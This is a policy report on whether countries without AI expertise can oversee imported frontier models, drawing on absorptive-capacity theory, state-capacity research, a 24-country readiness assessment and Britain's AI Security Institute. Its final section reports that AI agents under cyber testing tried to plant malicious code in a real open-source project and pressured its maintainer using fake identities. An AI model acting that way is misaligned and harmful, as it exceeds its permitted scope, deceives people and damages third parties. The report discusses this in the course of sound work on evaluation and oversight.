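# Can countries without AI expertise oversee imported frontier AI? Absorptive capacity and the global distribution of AI safety capability

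## What absorptive capacity and state capacity mean for AI oversight

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, while people, firms and ministries in nearly every country use them. For most governments, frontier AI is therefore an import, and the engineers, training data and test results are in another country's jurisdiction.

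Governments already oversee many products that their own industries could not make. Few countries build airliners, yet nearly all have an aviation authority. Those authorities use test methods that engineers settled long ago, and airliners change slowly. A government judging an AI model has to use test methods that researchers still dispute, and the developer may replace the model within months.

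Whether a government with few specialists can oversee imported frontier AI depends partly on its knowledge and partly on its institutions. Management scholars and economists call the knowledge side absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it. Development scholars call the institutional side state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its laws and policies. Neither group had AI in mind, so both concepts need some adapting.

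### The work of overseeing an imported model

Suppose a health ministry wants to give rural nurses an AI assistant that answers questions in the local language and runs on a foreign developer's model. Overseeing the assistant involves five tasks, each requiring some knowledge, access and legal power.

| Task | Knowledge | Access | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing which models are in use | How suppliers build products on top of other companies' models | Procurement records, supplier declarations, usage figures | A duty on suppliers and public bodies to declare the models they use |
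| Judging the developer's claims | How testers measure a model, and how a good score can mislead | The developer's test reports, preferably with methods and raw results | A right to demand documents, including from a company with no local office |
| Testing in local languages and uses | The language, the work (here, nursing) and the design of tests | The model itself, at a depth that suits the question | Permission, in law or by contract, to test and to publish the findings |
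| Setting and enforcing conditions | Which conditions would reduce a given risk, and how to check compliance | The system as nurses use it, with its logs | Power to fine, to suspend, or to exclude from public contracts |
| Responding to incidents | How to tell a fault in the model from a fault in the product or a misuse | Incident reports, logs, a contact at the developer | Compulsory reporting and power to order a halt |

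A ministry can't do the other tasks in the table without the first, which looks clerical and is easy to underrate. A model can enter a country under a local brand name, inside a translation tool or a bank's help desk, without the ministry knowing it is there.

Judging claims is harder than reading them. The developer in this example may well report a high score on a medical licensing examination in English. An official who understands evaluation (structured testing of what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold) will ask whether the examination questions were already in the training data, and whether the score is a good guide to the quality of answers in the local language. An official without that background may accept the score without asking either question. The ministry has an advantage in local testing because its nurses and linguists know things that the developer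 does not. But someone on the team also has to know how to design a test, and the team needs the right kind of access, which can range from the public product to the model's trained parameters.

Setting conditions on AI systems and responding to incidents raise legal questions. A small country may have little power over a company with no office or assets on its territory. Its strongest tool may be the purchase contract, because a ministry that buys a product can set terms without waiting for a new law.

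To oversee an imported model, a country needs access to information about it, the knowledge to understand that information, and the legal power to act on it. A country can lack any one of these while having the other two. For example, a ministry may hold a long safety report that nobody on its staff can read critically. A university laboratory may find a dangerous flaw, but no official it can report to has the power to suspend the product. All three requirements depend partly on money, and in some places a lack of money may limit oversight more than a lack of skill.

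### Absorptive capacity

Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argued in *Absorptive Capacity* that a firm's ability to profit from outside knowledge, whether from universities, suppliers or competitors, depends largely on what the firm already knows. Prior related knowledge lets it recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends.

They based the argument on the psychology of individual learning. People store new information by linking it to concepts they already have, so the more they know about a subject, the more easily they learn more about it. In one of their examples, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP, in part because the Pascal students understood what the programming concepts meant. This effect requires sustained practice on related problems rather than brief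 exposure, which is a reason to be sceptical of two-day workshops.

An organisation's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of what its members know. When most staff have expertise far from the outside field, a few people tend to become gatekeepers, who follow developments and explain them to colleagues. Cohen and Levinthal saw two weaknesses in this arrangement. Colleagues without some background of their own can't use what the gatekeepers tell them. And when a field changes fast and unpredictably, a central gatekeeper may not know which colleague needs which information, so the organisation does better when a broad range of its people have contact with the outside field. A government that puts all its AI expertise in one unit of a digital ministry faces both problems when that unit has to inform the drug regulator or the central bank.

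Cohen and Levinthal thought that an organisation could buy absorptive capacity, by hiring people or paying consultants, only to a limited degree when the knowledge has to fit with the rest of what the organisation does. Some of the necessary knowledge is about the organisation's own routines and needs, which newcomers learn by working there. A foreign evaluator on a six-month contract can test the nurses' assistant but will probably not know which office in the ministry can withdraw it.

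The most worrying part of the theory for a latecomer is what Cohen and Levinthal called lockout. An organisation that stops investing in a quickly moving field may never again be able to assimilate and exploit new information there, however valuable that information is. Without some absorptive capacity, the organisation does not notice signals that the field matters more than it thought, so it still does not invest. Because new knowledge builds on earlier knowledge, reaching any given level also takes more investment the longer the organisation waits, and starting may not seem worthwhile even once it has noticed. Cohen and Levinthal presented lockout as an extreme case and did not test it directly.

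Cohen and Levinthal tested the prediction that, if firms do research partly to be able to learn from others, they will spend more on it where outside knowledge is plentiful and hard to absorb. They combined a survey of research managers in American manufacturing with Federal Trade Commission data on 1,719 business units in 318 firms for 1975 to 1977. Research spending rose with the relevance to an industry of the basic sciences, whose findings are not aimed at any firm's needs (estimated coefficient 0.189). It did not rise with the relevance of the applied sciences, whose findings are easier to use (−0.080). Computer science was an exception among the applied fields and behaved more like a basic science. They suspected this was because of its pace, since an organisation needs a larger staff to keep up with a field that produces knowledge faster. The evidence is indirect, because they inferred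 learning from spending and did not observe it, but it suggests that firms with money at stake behave as though absorbing outside knowledge were expensive.

Zahra and George (2002) refined the idea in *Absorptive capacity* by separating a firm's potential capacity to acquire and assimilate knowledge from its realised capacity to use it. A regulator may have considerable potential capacity, with well-read staff who attend the international meetings, and still never change a decision because of what they learned. The second and third of the three questions differ in the same way.

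Lane and Lubatkin (1998), in *Relative Absorptive-Capacity and Interorganizational Learning*, objected that the original definition implied a firm could learn equally well from anyone. They treated absorptive capacity as a property of a pair of organisations, one teaching and one learning. An importing country's choice of teacher therefore matters. A small regulator may learn little from a technical exchange with a large American laboratory, whose engineers assume tools, staff and a working language that the regulator lacks. It may learn much more from a neighbouring country that dealt with the same product a year earlier.

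### From firms to regulators

Almost all research on absorptive capacity is about companies. *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines* reports that more than 10,000 papers, chapters and books cited the concept in its first twenty years, applying it in organisation theory, strategic management and economics. This leaves open how much of the research holds for a public regulator.

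The account of learning should also apply to regulators, since it does not depend on profit. Officials learn by relating new material to what they already know, and they need colleagues who can understand them. A regulator that has never examined a model will probably struggle to know what to ask for.

The account of firms' motives applies poorly to governments. A firm that falls behind loses customers, which alerts it to the problem. A regulator that falls behind may notice nothing until something goes wrong, which makes lockout more likely. But a firm can rationally leave a field altogether, while a government cannot leave AI as long as its citizens and ministries use it.

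Regulators also differ from the firms in Cohen and Levinthal's study in where they get their knowledge. Those firms learned from universities, suppliers and knowledge that leaked from rivals. A regulator often learns mainly from the company it regulates, which has reasons to be selective about what it shares. Cohen and Levinthal noted that buying information is generally difficult because the less informed party cannot tell what it is worth and the better informed party can take advantage. A ministry reading a developer's safety report is in a fairly similar position.

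Finally, "applying" knowledge means something different for a government than for a firm. A firm that understands a new process can usually just adopt it. To act on a danger it understands, a regulator also needs a legal power, a procedure, and superiors who will back the decision, none of which comes from learning more about AI.

### A model of countries that follow

Economists had a formal account of followers and leaders well before the term absorptive capacity existed. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, started from the example of American farmers, among whom those with more schooling adopted profitable innovations earlier. Nelson and Phelps thought this was because these farmers understood more of what they read in farm journals and government bulletins. They could tell promising ideas from unpromising ones, so they made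 fewer mistakes. A farmer with less schooling was prudent to wait until better-educated friends had succeeded with the technique.

They turned this into an equation. Let T be the best technology available and A the technology that the follower really uses. T grows at a constant rate λ. The follower closes some fraction Φ of the gap in each period:

dA/dt = Φ(T − A)

The learning rate Φ rises with education and is zero with no education. For oversight, T can stand for what the best-informed specialists know about frontier models, and A for what a given regulator knows.

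It helps to follow the ratio a = A/T, the follower's level as a share of the frontier. This ratio changes for two reasons: learning raises it by Φ(1 − a), and the growth of the frontier lowers it by λa. Hence

da/dt = Φ(1 − a) − λa = Φ − (Φ + λ)a

The ratio stops moving when the right-hand side is zero, which gives the steady state:

A/T = Φ/(Φ + λ)

In the long run, the follower's knowledge grows at the same rate as the frontier whatever its learning rate, but the learning rate determines how far behind the follower stays. Any departure from the steady state shrinks at the rate Φ + λ, so it halves every ln 2/(Φ + λ) years.

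If, to take hypothetical numbers, the frontier grows at λ = 0.5 a year and a regulator learns at Φ = 0.1, the regulator's knowledge settles at 0.1/0.6, or 17 per cent of the frontier. That is about what the leading specialists knew three and a half years earlier. In a field that moves at 2 per cent a year, the same regulator would settle at 83 per cent. This is one way to explain why an aviation authority of modest size can do respectable work while an AI office of the same size and talent struggles.

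Suppose a donor gives the regulator testing tools and training that lift it overnight from 17 to 50 per cent of the frontier but do not change its learning rate. The gain relative to the frontier halves in about 1.2 years, so the regulator is at 33 per cent by then, at 25 per cent after 2.3 years, and before long back near 17. Most of this loss comes from the frontier advancing rather than from the tools decaying. Suppose instead that the money goes into people and routines that raise Φ to 0.5. The regulator gains nothing on the first day, but it climbs towards 50 per cent and stays there. After about eleven months it overtakes the regulator that received the tools and training.

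Nelson and Phelps reached a related conclusion, that the return on schooling is greater the faster technology advances. In the example, with λ at 0.5, a 1 per cent improvement in the learning rate raises the regulator's long-run level by about 0.83 per cent, compared with about 0.17 per cent in the field that moves at 2 per cent a year.

They also called their models partial and "excessively simple", and several of the simplifications matter for regulators. The model treats the frontier as a stock of knowledge open to anyone able to use it, but AI developers keep much of theirs private, so a regulator with a high learning rate and no access would learn very little. In the model, a wider gap speeds up learning because there is more to pick up. Cohen and Levinthal argue that people don't absorb material too remote from what they already know, so a very wide gap would slow learning instead,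 and the equation doesn't allow for this kind of lockout. It also leaves out the loss of expertise, though a regulator that trains three good evaluators may well lose two of them to industry.

The model is too pessimistic in one respect. A regulator needs only enough knowledge for the five tasks, which it can have without matching the frontier. Some of these tasks, such as keeping a register of the AI models in use, require much less knowledge than others, so 20 per cent of the frontier level may be more than enough for one task and far too little for another.

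### What happens when economists test the idea

The closest test of the catching-up mechanism comes from Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen (2000), in *Mapping the Two Faces of R&D*, a working paper later published in a journal. The two faces are invention and learning, since research produces new things and also enables an industry to understand what others have produced. They give the example of the jet engine. Britain gave the plans to the United States during the Second World War, and redrawing them to suit American practice took ten months, even though Britain was willing to help and the Americans were highly capable.

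They followed 13 manufacturing industries in 12 member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich states, from 1970 to 1992. For each industry and year they identified the country with the highest productivity, meaning output from given amounts of labour and capital, and measured how far behind the others were. They found that research spending did more for productivity growth in countries that were further behind. On their preferred estimates, extra research spending equal to 1 per cent of output is associated with about 0.4 percentage points more productivity growth a year for an industry in the leading country, and about 1.1 points for one that is half as productive. The link between productivity growth and the share of the population with higher education was also stronger in countries that were further behind.

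Their result fits Nelson and Phelps well, but all twelve countries were already rich and industrialised, and a spending effect within that group may not extend to a country with no research base. Kneller and Stevens (2003), in *Absorptive Capacity and Frontier Technology*, used a different statistical method on nine industries in twelve of the organisation's members. They found that the level of education affected how efficiently industries used frontier technology, while the evidence for research spending was less robust. If one of the two effects carries over to government offices, it is more likely to be the effect of staff education.

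The best-known evidence for poorer countries concerns foreign direct investment, in which companies build or buy businesses abroad and bring their technology with them. *How Does Foreign Direct Investment Affect Economic Growth* (Lee, De Gregorio and Borensztein, 1994) examined flows from industrial countries to 69 developing countries over two decades. Foreign investment contributed more to growth than domestic investment did, but only in countries with a minimum stock of human capital.

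This influential finding has held up poorly in later data. Bénétrix, Pallan and Panizza (2022), in *The Elusive Link Between FDI and Economic Growth*, reproduced the schooling effect for 1970 to 1989, but it was only weakly significant. It was statistically indistinguishable from zero for 1975 to 1994 and disappeared after 1990. In the later period, foreign investment was associated with growth in the average country, and good local conditions, if anything, weakened the link. Bénétrix et al. tentatively suggest that better communications let multinational companies split up production and coordinate it from a distance, so host countries needed fewer abilities of their own to take part.

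If they are right, the threshold depends on how the technology is packaged. Frontier AI is packaged so that a nurse can use an assistant without knowing anything about machine learning, and a country may get much of the benefit with few specialists or none. Judging the assistant still takes specialists, though. Ease of use removes one of the pressures that used to push importing countries to learn, so the gap between what people use and what their government can assess may grow.

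### State capacity

Even if a regulator has learned enough to know that a product is unsafe, whether anyone acts on that knowledge depends on the rest of the state. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) tries to explain how governments and donors can spend decades and billions of dollars on reform and end up with so little additional ability to do things.

Isomorphic mimicry means adopting an institution's form, or what it looks like, without its function, or what it does. A government copies the laws, organisation charts and procedures of institutions that work elsewhere, and gains legitimacy and money from the resemblance without doing the work. The idea comes from sociologists of organisations. In the Solomon Islands, a foreign assistance mission spent millions of dollars on a modern courthouse and jail. Officials used the courthouse twice in its first year, while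 a backlog of 800 cases kept growing. In Mozambique, reformers introduced budget laws and an information system that few African states could match. On a standard international assessment, the country averaged a B for what was on paper and a C for what officials did in practice. Ministry staff complained that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

Nobody in these stories needs to be acting in bad faith. Donors find it easier to count laws passed and training sessions held than to measure whether an office does its job, so a minister who wants support has good reason to supply laws and training sessions. The same temptation exists in AI. A national strategy, an ethics board and a body with "AI safety" in its name are visible and fairly cheap, but they are weak evidence that anyone in the country could examine the nurses' assistant.

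Pritchett and colleagues also estimated how slowly capability grows, using three international ratings of how well governments function to calculate how long each country would need to reach Singapore's level at its average pace since independence. For example, on a scale with Somalia at 1 and Singapore at 10, Myanmar stood at 2.5 after sixty years of independence. It had gained at most 1.5 points in that time, and at that pace the remaining 7.5 would take another 300 years. For the fifteen weakest countries, the average was 672 years. That figure is a poor forecast because it assumes steady progress and rests on subjective ratings, and the three ratings give estimates from 325 to 1,204 years for those countries. The safer conclusion is that general state capacity hardly changes in the time it takes AI models to change, so a plan for AI oversight has to work with roughly the capacity a state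 already has.

Their other mechanism is premature load bearing, which means giving a young institution more tasks, and more complex ones, than it can handle. The institution fails in public and loses the support and the chance to learn that might have made it stronger. They also use this to explain why training so often disappoints. Training raises what staff could do in ideal conditions, but the extra skill has no effect on results if the organisation is overloaded or nobody rewards good work. Donors often respond by building a separate, well-funded unit to protect their project. The unit may do excellent work, but it tends to depend on resources that the rest of the government will never have.

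Pritchett and colleagues argue that copying suits problems with the same technical answer everywhere, such as vaccination or stopping hyperinflation, and fails where the work consists of many discretionary decisions and dealings with people, as in teaching or justice. AI oversight involves both kinds of work. Test software and shared question sets are more like vaccines, although somebody has to adapt them to the local language. Enforcing conditions in several hundred clinics is more like running courts. The cases Pritchett and colleagues describe come mostly from services that need large numbers of staff, whereas a few dozen good people could do much of the testing of models, so their pessimism probably applies more to the later tasks in the table than to the earlier ones.

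Cohen and Levinthal's theory of lockout implies that a government should start early, because entry gets harder with time. Pritchett and colleagues' theory of premature load bearing implies that it should avoid taking on too much too soon. A government can do both if it starts with a small team and holds back broad enforcement powers until that team has some experience. The team can register the models that ministries use, test one or two of them in local conditions, and send the results to whoever signs the purchase contracts. Pritchett and colleagues admit that fitting policy to existing capability is often unattractive to the professionals involved. It also leaves people unprotected in the meantime, and a government under pressure after a bad incident may find a comprehensive law much easier to announce.

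## How prepared 24 countries are to govern frontier AI

Several organisations have tried to measure how ready countries are to oversee AI. One unusually detailed attempt is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026 by the World Internet Conference, which runs a yearly summit on internet governance in Wuzhen, China. It grades 24 countries on what their governments, companies and researchers had put in place by 31 August 2026. The sample includes the United States and China, but most of the other 22 countries import their frontier AI.

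### How a country earns a grade

The assessment has six dimensions: institutions, technical safety and evaluation, verification and compliance, risk monitoring and response, accountability, and international cooperation. These are divided into 22 indicators, each based on four to ten yes-or-no items, for a total of 130 items. The assessors answered these mainly from laws, official announcements, standards catalogues and membership lists. Actions such as penalties or emergency exercises counted if they took place after the start of 2024. A general data protection law counted only if it mentioned AI. European Union law counted for France, Germany and Italy.

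The answers place a country in one of five tiers on each indicator, from S at the top down to D. A country gets the highest tier whose conditions it meets, rather than a total of points. For example, a country gets a B for incident reporting if it has a law obliging companies to report AI incidents and an official form for doing so, but has never published a record of an incident it handled. One published record would lift it to A. To reach S, it would also need formal arrangements for sharing information about incidents, and either reporting rules that cover near misses or a past response by its authorities to an incident listed in a public database.

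Oddly, the same rules give a B to a country with nothing but the official form, while a country that dealt with a real incident without any form or law may get only a C. The order is reversed for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Published test results alone earn a B, while official guidance on testing earns a C.

### Standards come first and control over deployment last

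The World Internet Conference treats S and A as signs of "relatively stable arrangements" and reports how many countries reach them. The table gives six of the indicators, with the easiest way to reach A.

| Indicator | Countries in S or A | What tier A requires |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds | National AI standards, participating membership of the international AI standards committee, and one further item, such as a published plan |
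| Monitoring risks | About two-thirds | A body responsible for monitoring, an official risk report, and either regular reports or a recent warning |
| Responding to incidents | About 40% | An emergency plan that covers AI, one supporting arrangement, and a recent exercise or real response |
| Red teaming and auditing | Fewer than 40% | Published system-level test results, plus either red-team results or both official guidance and checks before release |
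| Incident reporting | About a quarter | An official channel, a legal duty to report, and a recent record of an incident handled |
| Control over deployment | About a fifth | Approval or filing rules, a way to halt a system, and a recent case of halting or restricting one |

For a country that imports its models, the results are weak on all three requirements of oversight, which are getting information, understanding it and acting on it. More than 40 per cent of countries have stable arrangements for company disclosure, but only a quarter have them for incident reports. Nearly half do well on safety research, which helps them understand the information, and fewer do well on red teaming. Acting on it is harder still. Besides the low figure for control over deployment, fewer than 30 per cent have stable arrangements for cross-border disputes and enforcement, which a government needs when the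 developer is abroad.

The conditions explain part of this pattern. A country can meet the conditions for standards by adopting international ones word for word, whether or not anyone uses them. An A for control over deployment requires that an authority has halted or restricted an AI system since 2024, so a country where no such case arose cannot get one, however good its arrangements are. But the conditions do not explain all of the pattern, because more than half of the countries have an A for laws, which also requires a penalty, ban or investigation concerning a specific AI product.

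Several scoring items on testing and safeguards count what domestic companies publish, so a country with its own AI developers can earn credit from their reports, while an importing country has to earn it mostly through institutes and universities that test other people's models. None of the 130 items covers whether a country's evaluators can access a foreign developer's model before release, so a country could score well on testing and still depend entirely on what foreign developers choose to show it.

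### The two lower income groups

The assessors grouped the countries by World Bank income class. Thirteen are high-income. Eight are upper-middle-income: Brazil, China, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa, Thailand, Türkiye and Viet Nam. The other three, Egypt, Ethiopia and India, form a combined group of lower-middle-income and low-income countries.

High-income countries are much better prepared than the other two groups. The upper-middle-income countries and the three poorer countries have about the same overall readiness, but their weaknesses differ. The upper-middle-income countries most need to improve accountability and international cooperation, while the three poorer countries are weakest in technical testing and accountability. If this pattern held more widely, a poor country could match the middle group without first growing richer, and the two groups would need different help. Training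 evaluators would do more for the poorer countries, while some of the middle group may gain more from clearer legal responsibilities and from sharing incident reports with their neighbours.

Three countries are too few to support that conclusion. Technical testing has four indicators, so the group has only 12 grades in that dimension, and changing one grade moves its share by eight percentage points. The three countries also differ greatly. Cai and Guan (2026), in the Fudan University report *The Differentiated Global South*, sort developing countries by capability and priorities. They place India with Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, among states able to shape their own rules. Most members of the African Union, which includes Egypt and Ethiopia, fall into a type that puts development first. Including India in the group average may therefore make Egypt and Ethiopia look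 stronger than they are, and the average is a poor guide to other low-income countries.

The selection may have raised the poorer group's results as well. The assessors considered the availability of public information when choosing countries, and a government that publishes little about AI is probably doing less about it. Within the sample, though, a competent agency with a bad website would score too low, because a "no" means only that the assessors found no evidence in the sources they searched.

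### Who did the grading

The publisher is close to the Chinese government. Premier Li Qiang addressed the opening of the 2026 Wuzhen Summit and promised more technology transfer and knowledge sharing, according to *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026), an article from Xinhua, China's state news agency. The group that wrote the assessment came from the conference's staff, two Chinese universities and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which has links to the government. One of the three co-leads, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is at the University of Cambridge, and the contributors include European and African organisations.

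Any bias is more likely to be in the choice of items than in the answers, which others can check against public documents. Several items give credit for filing schemes, labels on AI-generated content and official rules for AI agents, all of which China has introduced. A government that relies on general product law or the courts would get less credit for the same protection. But the headline result does not favor China, whose income group falls well below the rich countries.

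The assessment gives no country an overall score, and it warns against treating the sample as a ranking or extending the findings to other countries. It is a study of public information, so it measures documents and recorded actions, and it involved no visits to regulators or observation of tests.

### Mimicry or a normal order of construction

In these results, countries are further along in making rules than in testing. This could be a sign of isomorphic mimicry, in which institutions take on the form of working ones without the function. It could also be the order in which any government would build these capacities, because a regulator needs legal power before it can suspend a product, and red teaming takes specialist staff, tools and years of steady funding.

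The 13 high-income countries in the sample offer a partial test of whether mimicry explains the gaps. If fewer than 40 per cent of the 24 countries do well on red teaming, at most nine do, so at least four of the high-income countries do not. By the same calculation, around eight or more of the 13 lack stable control over deployment. Mimicry in the usual sense, by weak states hoping for donors' approval, cannot explain gaps in countries that give aid. The difficulty of the work is a better explanation.

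The evidence is more worrying for poorer countries. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries on AI policy and human rights up to September 2025. Between its two editions, the average number of topics that developing countries covered in their AI frameworks rose from 2.5 to 4.7. Yet 78 per cent of these framework cases were non-binding, compared with 42 per cent in developed countries. Among cases with an active framework, there was evidence of implementation in 55 per cent across all countries and 45 per cent in developing countries. These figures are consistent with governments rushing to look prepared, but also with governments having only just started.

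A third explanation is bargaining power. In a foreword to the index by Adams and colleagues, Vilas Dhar, who heads a philanthropic foundation, argues that countries hesitate to bind companies whose technology they depend on and cannot replace. He rejects the idea that developing countries write weak rules because they lack legal skill, pointing to Peru's comprehensive binding law.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the laws and guidance of twenty jurisdictions, some rich and some not, that have no frontier developer. Sixteen addressed at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22 per cent of the provisions were binding, and outside the European Union none of the twenty made evaluation a binding duty for model developers. Almost every evaluation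 body lacked the power to act on its findings. Some of these governments set up testers first and gave them nothing to enforce, which is a different problem from having rules without testers. Dependence on foreign developers would explain why the gap appears in rich and poor jurisdictions alike, although the study did not test this.

The overall pattern looks more like an early stage of building governance than mimicry. That explanation will look right if testing and enforcement catch up with the rules over the next few years. If frameworks multiply and the share with evidence of implementation stays near 45 per cent, mimicry will be harder to dismiss. The next edition of the index by Adams and colleagues will cover the two years to September 2027. The World Internet Conference suggests that poorer countries start with institution building, international participation and knowledge sharing,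 which are sensible and cheap first steps but also easy to carry out for show.

### Where other measures agree

The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covers 174 economies. It combines digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation, and regulation, so it mainly measures whether an economy can benefit from AI. *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready* (Vota, 2026) gives average scores of 0.68 for advanced economies, 0.46 for emerging markets and 0.32 for low-income countries. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported 0.80 for Singapore, 0.77 for the United States, 0.63 for China and 0.49 for India.

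All three measures put rich countries well ahead. Scores in the Fund's index also drop clearly from emerging markets to low-income countries, but the 24-country assessment shows almost no such drop, most likely because the two group countries differently. The Fund classes India as an emerging market, while the 24-country assessment puts it in the poorest group. The index by Adams and colleagues suggests that a larger sample would look worse. On its scale of 0 to 100, the 39 African countries average 22, against 54 for Europe, and 31 of the 135 countries had no AI framework.

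The measures agree on the broad order of countries but much less on the detail. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) cites a comparison of seven AI-readiness indexes that found an average correlation of only 33 to 47 per cent between them. A donor choosing between two countries in the middle of the range could get different answers from different indexes.

### What a national score can miss

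A country's score also may not reliably show how well its people are protected. Albayaydh and Flechais studied this problem in cybersecurity, where governments and donors have relied on national assessments for longer. The most widely used assessment, the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations, places countries on five levels, from "start-up" to "dynamic". Assessors score each country after consulting officials, regulators, companies and civil society groups. Assessors and their partners have used the model more than 120 times in over 85 countries.

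Jordan's data protection law and national cybersecurity strategy both raise its score, but a national average doesn't capture the problems that Albayaydh, Flechais and their co-authors found in earlier fieldwork in Jordanian homes with internet-connected cameras and similar devices. Household members and visitors often did not know that the devices were recording them. They had no practical way to find out what the devices collected and no accessible place to complain. Domestic workers and children usually had no say in how the devices were set up.

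To see whether the problem went beyond Jordan, Albayaydh and Flechais read 15 published country reports based on the model, from Bhutan and the Gambia to Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Fourteen clearly described gaps in ordinary users' awareness. Twelve found that official channels for reporting problems were little used, hard to reach or fragmented. In the Gambia, for example, people consulted for the assessment did not trust that the regulator's hotline was the right channel. None of the reports, for rich or poor countries, covered who within a household controls a device. Only gaps in affordability and infrastructure seemed to depend on national income.

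Albayaydh and Flechais's check is limited because they chose the 15 reports themselves, used an AI tool for the first round of coding and had no second person code them independently. Their most detailed evidence is about home devices in one country, so applying it to frontier AI takes some inference. Even so, the 24-country assessment has the same gap, because a country can get credit for official incident channels, complaint channels that cover AI, and national AI literacy programmes without anyone checking how many people know they exist.

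As a cheap remedy, Albayaydh and Flechais suggest adding a few dozen survey questions in a handful of districts to each national assessment, along with test complaints by people posing as ordinary users. For the health ministry in the earlier example, that would mean asking rural nurses whether they know where to report a dangerous answer from their AI assistant, then sending in a test report and seeing how long a reply takes.

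## What it took Britain to test frontier models

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best available measure of what it takes to test frontier AI properly. National strategies and agency websites give little idea of this. The institute is the oldest of the AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models. Britain is also an importing country. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, and *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the country as dependent on American and Chinese models.

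### Money, people and computers

The British government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. That November, after an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). It renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up the science and technology ministry and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

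The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources. It can also draw on more than £15 million for research grants. Its former parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026), reported in July that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The budget comes to about £660,000 for each of 100 technical staff, though it also covers policy and operations teams. A government that matched the budget but had no public supercomputers would probably get a weaker institute.

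The institute pays less than the private sector, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing top technical people into government. The paper points to urgent, specialist recruitment that had the support of the Civil Service Commission, which oversees appointment on merit. The institute can offer recruits early access to the best models, a great deal of computing power, and an organisation that its founders designed to work like a startup. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, once led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Other staff came from the intelligence agencies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

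Britain seems to have bought a good deal of absorptive capacity, though Cohen and Levinthal doubted that an organisation could buy much of it. But conditions in Britain were unusually good. The country already had a leading AI laboratory, strong universities and a large signals intelligence agency, and the institute could mix newcomers from industry with officials who knew how government works. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe an industry of think tanks and testing firms that grew up around the institute and the Bletchley summit, with 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year in economic value. Few importing countries could hire from a similar industry.

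### One evaluation from start to finish

Testing a new model before its release takes about six steps, and the skill in short supply differs from one to the next.

Testing starts with access to the model. The institute has agreements with the major developers, but for each model someone still has to settle what the testers may use, for how long, and who will see the results. The public product is often not enough, because ordinary use can hide what a model is able to do. Evaluators commonly ask for a version with weaker safeguards, and they give it tools and sometimes an open internet connection. Few negotiators have the trust of both a laboratory's security team and a government, and former laboratory employees have an obvious advantage in this role.

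The testers then choose which risks to examine. The institute works on chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, the strength of safeguards, manipulation of people, and models that evade human control. Choosing well takes knowledge of real threats, such as which part of making a weapon stops most people who try. Some of that knowledge is secret, which is one reason the institute works with the national security agencies. This is also the biggest difference between Britain's needs and those of the health ministry with the nurses' assistant. The ministry wouldn't need secret knowledge to test whether the assistant gives safe advice on fever in a local language.

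The next step is to build the tasks. In a cyber task, the model might have to break into a practice network inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep its actions away from real systems. Each task needs a clear criterion for success and a solution the model could not have memorised in training. Few people know both the subject and how to design tests, and good sandbox engineers are nearly as hard to find.

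Even Britain's AI Security Institute has made mistakes in containing the models it tests. In late July 2026, agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project during the institute's cyber tests. They created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer into approving the code (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not actively monitored them (Wählisch, 2026, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*). Its own staff found the problem, which a less experienced team might have missed, then disclosed it and began changing their testing practices.

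With the tasks ready, the testers try to draw out the model's best performance, which specialists call elicitation. They vary the instructions, add tools, allow more attempts and pay for more computing. When they test safeguards, they look for ways around them, and they have found major gaps in every leading model. Elicitation is expensive, and people learn it by working on one model after another. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a briefing in which the institute argued that cheap tests can underestimate what a model can do. An institute with little money will therefore tend to find models safer than they are.

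Testers compare models with human experts because a score means little without knowing how people do on the same task. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50 per cent of the time on average, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024. The institute also measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can reliably complete. The AI minister told Parliament in September that this length had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). At that pace it grows about fivefold in a year, so tasks that challenge this year's models may be too easy for next year's. The scarce resource is experts' time, since experts have well-paid work elsewhere and a small country may have fewer than ten of them.

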